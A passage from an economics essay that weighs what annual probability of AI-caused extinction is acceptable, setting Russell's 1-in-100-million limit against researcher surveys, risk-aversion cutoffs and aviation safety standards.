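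The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the chance of extinction from AI to roughly 1 in 100 million a year. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that developers calculate the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI, which he calls the Compton constant, but this is an estimate of the risk rather than a limit on it. The median estimate of 5 percent in the survey of AI researchers is five million times Russell's limit, although the survey question gave no time period and included outcomes short of extinction.

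A high γ could not justify a limit as strict as Russell's if AI would otherwise deliver the growth that Jones assumed. Suppose that one year of AI permanently raises consumption by 8 percent. The cutoff for that year is 1.3 percent at γ = 1 and 1.2 percent at γ = 3. It is still 0.17 percent at γ = 100, which would make a person refuse almost any gamble with her income. With v at 6, γ would have to be about 17 million before the planner refused a risk of slightly more than 1 in 100 million.

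The aviation standard shows one way a limit can be far below a cutoff. According to Noetel, the risk of death on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million. For a passenger whose VSL is $10 million, that risk costs 33 cents. If a trip is worth $300 more to her than she pays for it, she should be willing to board at a risk of 1 in 33,000, about 900 times higher. Airlines are much safer than that because engineers found ways to prevent crashes for less than the value of the lives saved. The 94 percent of Australians in the 2025 survey who expected AI to be at least as safe as flying may similarly have been saying what they think developers can achieve, rather than the highest risk they would accept if safety could not improve.

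The same reasoning can support a strict limit for AI. If delaying AI a few years for research can remove most of the risk, a planner with γ = 1 has good reason to insist on the delay, even though she would accept a 36 percent risk if the only alternative were never to use the technology. Someone with γ = 1 might also support a limit like Russell's because she gives future generations full weight, doubts that the promised growth will arrive, or believes that nobody may impose such a gamble without consent.
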